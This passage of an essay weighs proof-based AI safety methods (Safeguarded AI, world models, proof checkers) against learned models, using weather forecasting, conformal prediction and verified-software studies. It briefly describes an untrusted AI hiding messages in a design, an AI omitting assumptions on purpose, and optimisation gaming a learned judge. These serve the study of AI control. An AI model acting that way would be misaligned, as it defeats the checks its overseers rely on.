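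He then argues that the most serious threats involve things nobody can model precisely. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the body together, perhaps over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Social effects are even harder to model, because a person who receives a misleading answer from a chatbot might post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and the modellers wouldn't know whose minds to include.

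A good model would also need data about the starting state of the world. Dickson's example is a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took researchers years to make and fills 1.4 petabytes. He doubts AI will remove these obstacles in time, because an AI that only matches human experts would face problems those experts have already spent millions of hours on. Finally, someone with a proof about a machine still has to establish that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

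Advocates of formal models dispute the first step because physicists already know the laws governing everyday events, and each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in those laws. Critics answer that the connections between successive levels of description are mostly local and rely on measurement. A person who knew quantum field theory but had never seen ice would have no idea, in practice, how water freezes under high pressure. If the critics are right, even a model of simple materials depends partly on data, and the proof of sound abstraction that level 4 requires is a long way off for anything complicated.

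Dickson's argument only partly supports the second view. He gives good reasons to think that a formal model of society would be too crude to support a strong guarantee, but he doesn't argue that a learned model would support one. Developers of learned models also need data about the starting state, and their customers also need to know which system they are dealing with. Anyone who wants to rely on a learned model because of its record needs a separate argument for doing so.

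### Writing the uncertainty into the model

In a comment on Dickson's essay, Martinez Suñe objected that Dickson had misdescribed the approach. He acknowledged that advocates differ in what they claim, but said the design doesn't depend on proving that the chance of failure is zero, because the specification can include probabilities of harm. Ammann makes the same point by distinguishing several kinds of proof. One kind shows that something never happens, for example that two subsystems never run at once. Another gives a sound bound, such as at most a 1 per cent chance that a component exceeds 15 degrees. A weaker kind shows only that an estimate would approach a correct bound if the computation ran long enough, so anyone who stops it early can't be sure how far off the estimate is.

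This reply fully answers the charge that the programme promises certainty. It also partly answers Dickson's worry about data, because a proof can cover a range of starting states instead of one exact state. If a proof about a drug pump holds for every patient who weighs between 40 and 150 kilograms, the verifier doesn't need a particular patient's weight.

The reply doesn't help with causes the modellers never thought of. They can leave the patient's weight open because they know it matters. If the drug also reacts with a common food and nobody has noticed, the model has no variable for food to leave open. Nondeterminism can cover such a gap only if the modellers allow the outcome itself to vary freely, and then they may be unable to prove anything useful. Monitors and a backup system help only if the first sign of trouble comes early enough to act on.

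One of Ammann's own examples shows how much the reply may depend on learning. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers represented it with three extra springs. The robot could beat most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that the spring abstraction has no certified error bound. The case shows that a simple model can stand in for complicated physics, but the engineers fitted the simulation to data, and the evidence that it worked was success at a game, as a follower of Sutton would expect.

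Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie each certificate to a particular system, so that the proof describes the machine actually in use. Owners would still need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Ammann thinks the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and where small disturbances don't grow chaotically, and so concedes much of what Dickson says about chatbots and individual people. The remaining disagreement is mostly about subjects such as biology, where scientists understand many mechanisms but can't yet assemble them into a complete model.

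### Every method rests on assumptions

Ammann also repeats the reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions and that a world model makes them explicit. But Ammann claims only that it isn't clear formal models need more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones, unless somebody solves the much harder problem of giving AI systems the right goals.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects formal models merely because models are imperfect. Testers also assume, often without saying so, that the system's future circumstances will resemble the tests. Writing an assumption down has practical benefits too. In the hospital example, the manager could read that the model depends on the fire doors opening outwards and arrange for someone to update the model after any building work.

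A detailed model can rest on many assumptions. If there are 200, each independently 99.9 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 82 per cent. Some false assumptions would be harmless, so the chance of an accident is lower than 18 per cent. But the proof doesn't apply to the real system if any assumption it uses is false. A long test of the whole system relies on fewer assumptions, though they are broader and harder to check.

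The reply is also weaker on truth than on auditability. An auditor can find a false assumption more easily when somebody has written it down, and a neural network has no comparable list of assumptions. But if the people who built a flood model forgot that autumn leaves can block drains, they won't have listed clear drains among its assumptions, so the auditor has to know enough about drains to notice the omission.

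## The view that the lesson covers how artifacts are made, not how they are accepted

People who reject premise 3 think that search and learning would produce formal models too, so these models can benefit from growing computation as much as chess programs did. Engineers wouldn't have to write a model of a hospital from scratch, but they would still have to decide whether to accept one.

### What has to be trustworthy

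The view relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them in a minute. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess.

A safety proof can work the same way. Engineers write the specification and their assumptions about the world, or have a machine draft them. A finder, which can be any program, then searches for a design and a proof that the design meets the specification under those assumptions. It has to write the proof in a formal language, where each step follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules. The proof checker rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Finally, people read the specification and assumptions and decide whether they are good enough to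 rely on.

| Part | Must people trust it? | What happens if it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | No | It finds no proof, or the checker rejects the one it finds |
| Proof checker | Yes | It may accept a false proof |
| Specification | Yes | A design can meet it and still do harm |
| Assumptions about the world | Yes | The proof may not apply to the real system |

The checker is probably the easiest of the trusted parts to get right, because it can be small and doesn't have to change when finders improve. In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 plan for the British research programme of that name, Ammann says that as proof search grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit those most carefully.

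Ammann also wants checkers to accept evidence other than line-by-line proofs. Suppose a neural network controls a power grid, and nobody can write a proof that the grid stays stable. A finder could instead look for a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the system a number, like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the number keeps falling until the system settles, the system is stable. People often can't write such a function for a complicated system, but they may be able to train a network to represent one. The checker then only has to confirm that the number falls from every state, which is far easier than finding the function.

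### A neural network solves an equation

Dalrymple gave a similar example in a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*. A differential equation relates a quantity to the rate at which it changes. Some of these equations, such as the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, are short but very hard to solve. But if a neural network proposes a solution, anyone can substitute it into the equation and measure how far the two sides are from being equal.

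For a simple case, suppose a drug leaves a patient's blood at a rate proportional to the amount still there. Let y be the level in milligrams per litre after t hours, and assume

y′ = −y, with y(0) = 1

The specification requires the level to be below 0.45 after one hour, when the patient will receive a second drug. A network proposes

u(t) = 1 − 0.95t + 0.32t²

This candidate starts at the right level. If it solved the equation exactly, u′ + u would be zero throughout. Substituting it gives

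r(t) = u′(t) + u(t) = 0.05 − 0.31t + 0.32t²

The leftover r is called the residual. During the hour it stays between about −0.025 and 0.06, so its size never exceeds 0.06.

A small residual doesn't by itself show that the candidate is close to the true solution. That takes a stability result, which is a theorem about how much a solution can change when something slightly disturbs the equation. For this equation and a candidate with the right starting level, the result is

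|u(t) − y(t)| ≤ (1 − exp(−t)) × max |r|

After one hour, the right-hand side is about 0.63 × 0.06, or 0.038. The candidate gives a level of 0.37, so the true level can't be above 0.408, and the design meets the specification. In this case we can also work out the true level, about 0.368, but the check doesn't depend on it.

For other equations, a small residual can allow a large error. If the quantity grows according to y′ = y, a residual of up to 0.06 allows an error of 0.06 × (exp(t) − 1), which is about 0.10 after one hour and about 1,300 after ten. Small disturbances also grow quickly in turbulent fluids, so even with a small residual, we may know little about where the fluid will be later. The checker must also bound the residual at every moment. That is easy for the formula above but much harder for a large network, and measuring the residual at a thousand moments wouldn't prove anything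 about the moments in between.

### Readable assumptions and unreadable proofs

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple for The Cognitive Revolution, asked whether the world models in this approach would be fully explicit. Dalrymple said the assumptions would be symbolic and scientists could read them, but the proofs might be too complex for anyone to follow. He said the proofs could contain neural networks as long as they also bounded the networks' errors. In the drug example, a doctor can read and question the assumption y′ = −y even if the network's formula has a million terms.

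He also said that people often mistake such a model for a simulator. Someone could use it to prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent, but not to predict the weather fifteen years ahead. A large proof would combine smaller ones through assume-guarantee reasoning. For example, engineers might prove that each substation in a power grid keeps its voltage within limits if its neighbours do, and then prove that these results combine into one for the whole grid.

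Dalrymple expects the assumptions to stay readable because the best scientific theories are short. He thinks the scientific community as a whole could just about comprehend the assumptions, and that thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists could audit them with help from AI. The best engineering designs, by contrast, can be enormously complicated, like a graphics processor with billions of components, so he expects solutions to large problems, and the proofs that they work, to be beyond human comprehension.

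That many auditors would partly answer Sutton's worry about hand-checked knowledge. At a minute per pair, 100,000 people could check the 50 million pairs among ten thousand rules in about eight hours. A million rules, however, would take them more than nine years without a break, unless the model were built so that most of its parts didn't interact. Dalrymple's argument also applies better to physical laws than to particular facts, such as which way a hospital's fire doors open.

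He names supply chains, aerospace, drug manufacturing and power grids as suitable domains. For biological threats, he would avoid the hardest modelling. Proving that a genetic sequence isn't a dangerous virus is very difficult, but engineers might be able to prove that an automated factory makes only protective masks.

If many designs would pass, an untrusted finder could still hide a message in the shape of a mask through its choice of design. Dalrymple would add perhaps fifty ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest surface or the most even curvature, until only one design qualified. His estimate that tasks with unique solutions generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP partly answers Ammann's critic, though he gave no calculation.

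### ARIA stops paying for a finder

Dalrymple developed much of this approach at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, where he directed a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan was to fund machine learning as well as tools for modelling and checking. According to an archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one non-profit would have received £18 million to develop the machine learning.

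ARIA dropped that strand in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's money. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, which had been meant mainly for controlling physical systems and would now also cover software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge.

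Dalrymple hoped AI companies would train their models with these tools too. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without writing correct code, but it is much harder to get incorrect code past a trusted kernel that accepts only a proof covering every case.

The change looks like an application of the bitter lesson by a programme that critics accuse of ignoring it. ARIA gave up on building a specialised finder because general-purpose models were likely to overtake it, and it put more money into ways of deciding what to accept. This is good evidence of what the programme's leaders believed about finders, but it doesn't show that their checking tools will work.

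ARIA has since changed the programme's applications as well, cancelling the next stage of its work on physical systems and making cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. A further call opened in September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, says that a central team of testers will attack each verified system, which could expose false assumptions.

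ARIA said it made the change because AI had advanced faster than it had projected and because cybersecurity most urgently needed reliable tools. Dalrymple had also pointed out that results come faster in information technology. These reasons are sensible, but the change makes the programme a weaker test of the objection from the bitter lesson. Proofs about software mostly depend on processors and protocols that people designed, so eight successful projects would be little evidence that anyone can write a sound model of a hospital.

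Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. For subjects such as climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests that verifiers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, which is a considerable concession because a consistent model can still be false.

The tools for physical systems are also unfinished. In July 2026 Dalrymple said the work on world models was nearly all theory, and that a document of several hundred pages setting it out was due in September. Kolm, a combined proof checker and shared database of proofs, existed only as early code. Dalrymple expected some useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme ends.

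### Why Dalrymple moved on

Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in spring 2026 and became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as routine, since he had served almost all of a director's usual three-year term. It gives no personal reasons.

In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said his original plan was to develop a safe way of using AI and then have every country and company with enough computing power adopt it. He no longer thinks an agreement to do this is possible, mainly because of a reported Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. If China's leaders expect to overcome that bottleneck, they have less reason to agree to slow down. He also thinks his method would already have to be ready to prevent the deployment of a dangerous superintelligence.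 But he still considers the method technically feasible, so his change of mind isn't a concession to the bitter lesson.

He now expects many AI systems to have good values and some to go rogue. The well-behaved ones could use the programme's tools to prove things to each other, cooperate, and defend people against the rogue ones. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent. Part of his case comes from published research suggesting that language models represent good and evil along a single direction, so that training on one virtue tends to strengthen others. Much of the rest comes from his own conversations with models, which he finds increasingly wise. He admits that this evidence is personal: "I can't even transfer the evidence". Even if it justifies his own beliefs, it can't give a regulator justified trust in an AI system, so outsiders still need proofs they can check.

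### Two approaches that rely more on computation

*The Sweet Lesson* calls for safety methods themselves to improve with computation, not just the finder. One of its examples is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a longer debate should give people more confidence that they are rewarding honesty. Such a method works only if the result it would reach with unlimited resources is safe. Theorists would work out what that result is, and experimenters would check whether a real system meets the conditions for approaching it.

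With a proof checker, extra computation yields more proofs but doesn't make any accepted proof more certain. If the computing budget runs out early, the engineers have no proof. A debate that stops early still produces a verdict, but it may be that nobody knows how far to trust it.

Where the computation goes also matters. A reader of the post described an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to score well with a learned judge of its answers. The judge's scores kept rising, but the true quality of the answers eventually fell. A larger judge reduced this gap, so extra computation helped when the researchers used it to evaluate the answers.

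Bengio, Cohen and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and propose learning the world model itself. Their Scientist AI would have no goals and would only explain data and answer questions. One part generates theories of cause and effect and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. Another part, a neural network called the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories.

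Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial probability. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one is three bits longer. The shorter theory is then eight times as probable, so if these are the only candidates, their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter theory implies that an action is harmless and the longer one gives it a 90 per cent chance of causing harm, the weighted average chance of harm is 10 per cent. A guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the action, but a system that relied only on the more probable theory would allow it.

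The inference machine can't consider every theory, so its answers are approximate. Bengio and colleagues would train it on examples generated from the theories, so it could keep improving without more real data. With more computation, its answers should approach the correct probabilities, but this is guaranteed only in the limit. If the search never finds the longer theory in the example, the system will report no risk of harm, and its answer won't show that a theory is missing. To reduce this danger, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory that scientists have proposed. As of early 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories about particular domains.

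In both Scientist AI and Dalrymple's design, people should be able to read the theories but may not be able to follow the reasoning from them. The designs differ in how people come to accept an answer. Dalrymple requires a proof that the answer follows from the assumptions, to within a stated error. Users of Scientist AI can ask for more detailed explanations and look at estimates of its error, but the design doesn't require an independent program to confirm each answer, so they would be relying largely on the training having gone well.

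### Errors the checker can't catch

The main objection to the split between finder and checker is that a checker tests the proof but not its assumptions. Suppose a patient with weak kidneys clears the drug at half the assumed rate. After one hour the true level is about 0.61, above the limit of 0.45, but the proof contains no mistake and the checker is right to accept it. Labenz had this worry about world models generally, and told Dalrymple that he seemed to be "passing off my uncertainty from one place to another". Ammann concedes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, her call for cybersecurity projects, that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system is still hard.

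Dalrymple replies that the uncertainty has moved to a better place. Scientists have tested their theories for centuries at scales far beyond those that matter for power grids or factories, and the theories that survived are short enough to read. An auditor who sees the assumption about the drug can ask about patients with weak kidneys. The engineers could then assume only that the rate lies between half and 1.2 times the original figure. Under that assumption, the one-hour limit could not be proved, so the finder would fail and the patient would be safer as a result. If the hospital waited 100 minutes before giving the second drug, a proof would be possible again.

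Ammann also wants tools that help auditors find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. But AI systems would help people write and review the assumptions, and an AI doing that is no longer an untrusted finder. It could leave out weak kidneys, by mistake or on purpose. Ammann says AI agents shouldn't need blind trust, but she accepts that how much they can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

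Better finders also make it more important that the assumptions are correct. For example, a model of a bridge might include traffic but omit wind. A human engineer's first design might survive a storm because it happens to contain more steel than the traffic requires. A powerful finder looking for the cheapest design that provably carries the traffic will remove that steel, since the model includes no load that requires it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar effect in learned models, where optimisation discovers "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Growing computation therefore does affect acceptance, because a stronger finder can make a previously harmless gap in the model dangerous.

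Auditors can use more computation too. Before anyone starts optimising, a program could search decades of accident reports for events that the model rules out. It would soon find bridges that fell in high winds, but it couldn't find a cause of collapse that nobody has recorded.

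## Whether learned or hand-built models are sounder

A car that brakes on a level road stops after v²/(2μg) metres, where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), it stops in about 29 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and about 68 metres on a slippery road with μ = 0.3.

Suppose 1 per cent of the roads a car uses are slippery and the rest are dry. A predictor that always predicts 29 metres is wrong by about 0.4 metres on average. A cautious model that gives only an upper limit of 68 metres is wrong by about 38 metres on average if we treat the limit as a prediction. The predictor's average error is nearly a hundred times smaller, but only the cautious model is sound. If a car relies on the predictor and leaves a gap of 30 metres, it will hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second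 on a slippery road.

Suppose the road ices over and μ falls to 0.1. The car then needs about 204 metres to stop. Whoever wrote the cautious model assumed that μ never drops below 0.3, so the limit of 68 metres is false. A car that leaves that much room will still be travelling at about 16 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle.

| Road | Real stopping distance | Predictor's answer of 29 m | Cautious limit of 68 m |
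|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, μ = 0.7 | 29 m | Correct | True, but 39 m more than needed |
| Slippery, μ = 0.3 | 68 m | 39 m too short | True |
| Icy, μ = 0.1 | 204 m | 175 m too short | False, 136 m too short |

An engineer could just as easily have written down 29 metres, and a learning system could have arrived at 68. We need experiments to find out which mistakes each kind of model makes in practice. Researchers have tested both kinds, though rarely on the same problem.

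### Taxi rides and planetary orbits

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a neural network that predicts sequences well has also learned the structure that produced them. They trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan, each represented as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The most accurate network, trained on random walks over the street map, chose a legal turn 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that its routes implied, it looked little like Manhattan, and the network performed badly when they forced it to take detours.

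People often cite this result as evidence that learned models lack a coherent picture of the world, but later work complicates that interpretation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did much better on the taxi task. The experiments also changed the test journeys so that none required planning further ahead than the training rides did, because a network with a good map might still plan badly.

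Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then looked inside the network trained on random walks and found a very good map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell with at least 90 per cent accuracy from the network's internal activity whether the taxi was there. For 99.4 per cent, the internal pattern gave exactly the right set of legal turns. The network also used this map. When the researchers edited its internal record of the taxi's position, it navigated from the new position.

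Even so, the network made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of long test rides and on 25.6 per cent of rides with forced detours. Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to how the network stores the map. It packs 4,516 intersections into a small part of its internal space, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for a different intersection can take over. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 per cent of positions in training met both conditions, compared with 5.4 per cent in the long rides. When the researchers strengthened the signal, much of the error disappeared.

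A sound model may allow too much, so an illegal turn doesn't in itself make a model unsound. But the pattern for an intersection also lowers the probability of turns that are illegal there. A network that misidentifies the taxi's location can therefore be unsound, because it can rule out a turn the taxi could really take. So even with a nearly perfect internal map, the network must also keep track of the taxi's location to be sound.

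In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a different kind of test, using planetary orbits. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions. Astronomers since Kepler had also been able to predict orbits, but Newton's laws let them calculate other quantities too, such as the force on a planet. To test whether the network could do the same, the researchers trained it further on a small sample of true forces and had it predict the rest.

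The network's answers were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas for the network's answers. None resembled Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. One formula depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered the correct law every time.

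This matters for safety proofs because they often depend on quantities that the model was never tested on. The network would predict a planet's position next week very accurately, but an engineer couldn't rely on it for the planet's pull on a passing spacecraft, and its record on positions wouldn't reveal the problem.

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues further trained networks that played the board game Othello to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had errors but still gave the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to have kept what their training score required and merged positions that differed in other ways. A formal modeller also merges states, for example by ignoring the colour of a car, but decides what to ignore based on the safety specification rather than a training score.

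The orbit study is limited evidence for two reasons. First, it tested what the network did after further training, which may not have drawn on everything the network had learned. The taxi network's behaviour also suggested a hopeless map, but examining its internals revealed a better one. Second, the researchers generated the data from Newton's laws and left out the pull between planets, so a hand-built model based on those laws was almost certain to do at least as well as the network.

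### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a fairer comparison because the atmosphere was not designed to fit the equations. Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which use equations scientists wrote to describe how air moves and exchanges heat. Newer AI models learn from decades of past weather and now often have smaller average errors.

In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested how well learned and hand-built models forecast weather more extreme than anything in the training data. For each month and each cell of a grid covering the land outside Antarctica, they identified the record temperatures and wind speeds from 1979 to 2017, then counted every value in 2020 that broke those records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one event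 often set records in many neighbouring cells. They compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

Over the whole year, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme weather in their training data. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, April 2026) predicts that newer AI models that forecast probabilities will probably have the same difficulty.

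Two preprints from October 2026 dispute this. Both point out that AI models that give a single forecast are often trained to minimise squared error, which is best done by predicting the average of all possible outcomes. In the braking example, the average stopping distance is 0.99 × 29 + 0.01 × 68, or about 29.4 metres. A model with the exact probabilities would give that answer for every road and be almost 39 metres short on each slippery one. HRES instead calculates one physically possible future, so it can forecast an extreme. Any forecast of the average also looks too mild when it is judged only on days that turned out to be extreme, and the error grows as the days get more extreme. Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting cases by outcome was a problem and found similar results when they selected by forecast, but that check didn't change what the AI models were trained to predict.

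*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles instead. An ensemble is a set of perhaps fifty forecasts that together show the range of possible weather. For heat over land in 2022, two AI ensembles did better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Their scores for predicting three days ahead whether a record would be broken were 21 and 24 per cent better.

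One of their measures comes close to a test of soundness, because it shows how often a hospital planner would have been wrong to treat the hottest member of an ensemble as an upper limit. When a heat record was broken, the temperature exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble 39 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. The figures were 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for the other AI ensemble. In London on 19 July 2022, every member of the physics-based ensemble was still too cool in the forecast made twelve hours ahead.

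These figures depend partly on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's own estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast. When they used ERA5 instead, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, the AI ensembles lost some of their advantage and fell behind on some measures. The European Centre's estimate contained 795,818 cases of record heat and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations again favoured the AI ensembles, but by a smaller margin. Between 50 and 52 per cent of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

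Wessel and colleagues also applied a simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, using its errors from 2018 and 2019. Its misses fell sharply, to between 9 and 16 per cent of records, about the same as WeatherNext 2. The corrected forecasts predicted records too often and still had worse overall scores than the AI ensembles. But if missing an extreme is much worse than a false alarm, a physics model with a small learned correction may be nearly as useful as a fully learned one.

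*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. In forecasts two days ahead, all four scored better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records. Three did better on wind, and the fourth did considerably worse. The AI advantage on heat grew as temperatures went further beyond the old record, whereas a soft ceiling would be expected to shrink it.

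However, their scores combine missed records with false alarms, and only the misses bear on soundness. About 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat far beyond the old records about eight times as often as it happened, while WeatherNext 2 predicted it about two thirds as often as it happened. There were only 28 such cases, and WeatherNext 2's forecasts for them were about 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ones. A safety engineer might reasonably prefer the physics-based ensemble despite its worse overall score.

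Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020. For temperature, the most accurate model depended on the reference data. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever source they used. The claim that AI models can't forecast unprecedented heat now looks wrong, or at least much too general, but the original finding about wind may still hold for the older models. Both new studies cover only one year. The AI models also rely partly on physics, since physics-based models helped produce their training data and the starting conditions for most of their forecasts.

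### What conformal prediction guarantees

A learned model can also come with a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), can add one to almost any predictor, including an opaque neural network.

Suppose engineers want a limit on stopping distance that holds at least 90 per cent of the time. They record 99 stops that the predictor didn't train on and note how far each stop exceeded the prediction. They sort these errors from smallest to largest, take the 90th, and add it to every future prediction. The next stop is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 errors, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that its error is no larger than the one they added. In general, with n recorded cases and an accepted failure rate of α, they add the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded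 up. The guarantee is then

P(new case within the limit) ≥ 1 − α

The proof holds for any predictor and any distribution of errors, as long as the new case and the recorded cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. Random draws from the same set of roads are exchangeable.

But the guarantee is an average over all roads. If 1 per cent of roads are slippery, about one of the 99 recorded stops will be on a slippery road, so the 90th error is almost certainly zero and the limit stays at 29 metres. That limit fails on every slippery road, even though it holds on 99 per cent of all roads, which is more than the engineers asked for.

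The engineers can do better by setting a higher target. With 999 recorded stops and a target of 99.5 per cent, they would add the fifth largest error. About ten of the stops would have been on slippery roads, so the limit would usually be 68 metres. They would have reached the cautious model's limit without knowing anything about friction, which is a success for learning. The limit still wouldn't protect them on ice, because none of the recorded roads were icy.

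Another option is to calibrate dry and slippery roads separately, which gives a guarantee for each group. But somebody has to identify the groups in advance, and the car has to know which kind of road it is on before it brakes. No method can avoid this difficulty entirely. Barber, Candès and colleagues, in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), showed that a guarantee for each individual input, without further assumptions about the data, generally requires ranges too wide to be useful. Statisticians have also extended conformal prediction to changing conditions, but some of these methods need to know how the conditions will change. Others only restore the average over a long series of cases, and widening the limits later does little for a car that is already on ice.

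Safety engineers face the same problem when they measure failure rates. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's failure rate as the total probability of the inputs on which it is wrong. Those probabilities come from an operational profile, a description of how often each input occurs in use. If we count a predicted stopping distance as wrong when it is more than five metres too short, the predictor fails on 1 per cent of roads in the original profile. In a region where 20 per cent of roads are slippery, it fails on 20 per cent of roads.

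### Where verified software failed

Most evidence about hand-built models with proofs comes from software. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into processor instructions. Its developers proved that the translated program behaves as the original requires. The proof relies on hand-written models of the programming language C and of the processor.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. The researchers' tool, Csmith, writes random but valid C programs that print a number summarising their results. They compiled each program with several compilers, and if the compiled versions printed different numbers, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed or silently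 produced wrong code.

The faults the researchers found in CompCert were in parts its developers had not verified. Six bugs in the unverified front end, which reads the program and prepares it for translation, caused the compiler to produce wrong code. In one, the compiler confused two ways of comparing whole numbers. After the developers fixed these bugs, the researchers used about six years of processor time to look for more wrong-code errors in the new version and found none. They kept finding errors in the corresponding parts of other compilers.

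Another fault was in CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The model omitted this limit because the developers expected a later tool, the assembler, to reject such numbers. The assembler did reject them, so no wrong program resulted. As with the cautious braking model on ice, the proof was correct but the model left out a real limit.

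In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in three research systems with formal proofs. A distributed system is a program that runs on several computers at once, such as a database with copies in different cities. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. None were in the verified protocols, which are the rules the computers use to coordinate. Three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and 11 were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system. For example, a proof might assume that each message arrives only once, while the real network sometimes delivers it twice.

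These results are good evidence that formal proof removes the errors it covers, since the bug hunters were motivated to find exceptions. Most of the remaining faults were in places where the developers had made assumptions about the surroundings, which made them easier to look for. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that concentrated on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. But the two studies covered only four verified systems, and failing to find a bug in a proved component doesn't show that it has none.

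Computers are also easy to model by hand. People designed the processor and wrote a manual for it, so a modeller who misses a limit can look it up. Bensalem and colleagues think that engineers can make conventional software extremely reliable partly because specifications exist. They think this level of reliability is unlikely for machine learning models, which people generally use where no one can write a full specification. If they are right, CompCert's success is good evidence that careful modelling works for a domain like a processor, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a city street.

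### When a model may be wrong at any step

A model can be useful even if it might be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability that a model is right at all n steps. The bound assumes that a model that has been right so far has at least a 1 − ε chance of being right at the next step, and it applies whether people wrote the model or a machine learned it.

For long tasks, ε has to be tiny. A car whose control system makes ten decisions a second goes through 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in ten thousand, the lower bound on the probability of an hour's safe driving is below 3 per cent, though the true probability could be higher. To raise the bound to 99 per cent, ε would have to be about one in 3.6 million.

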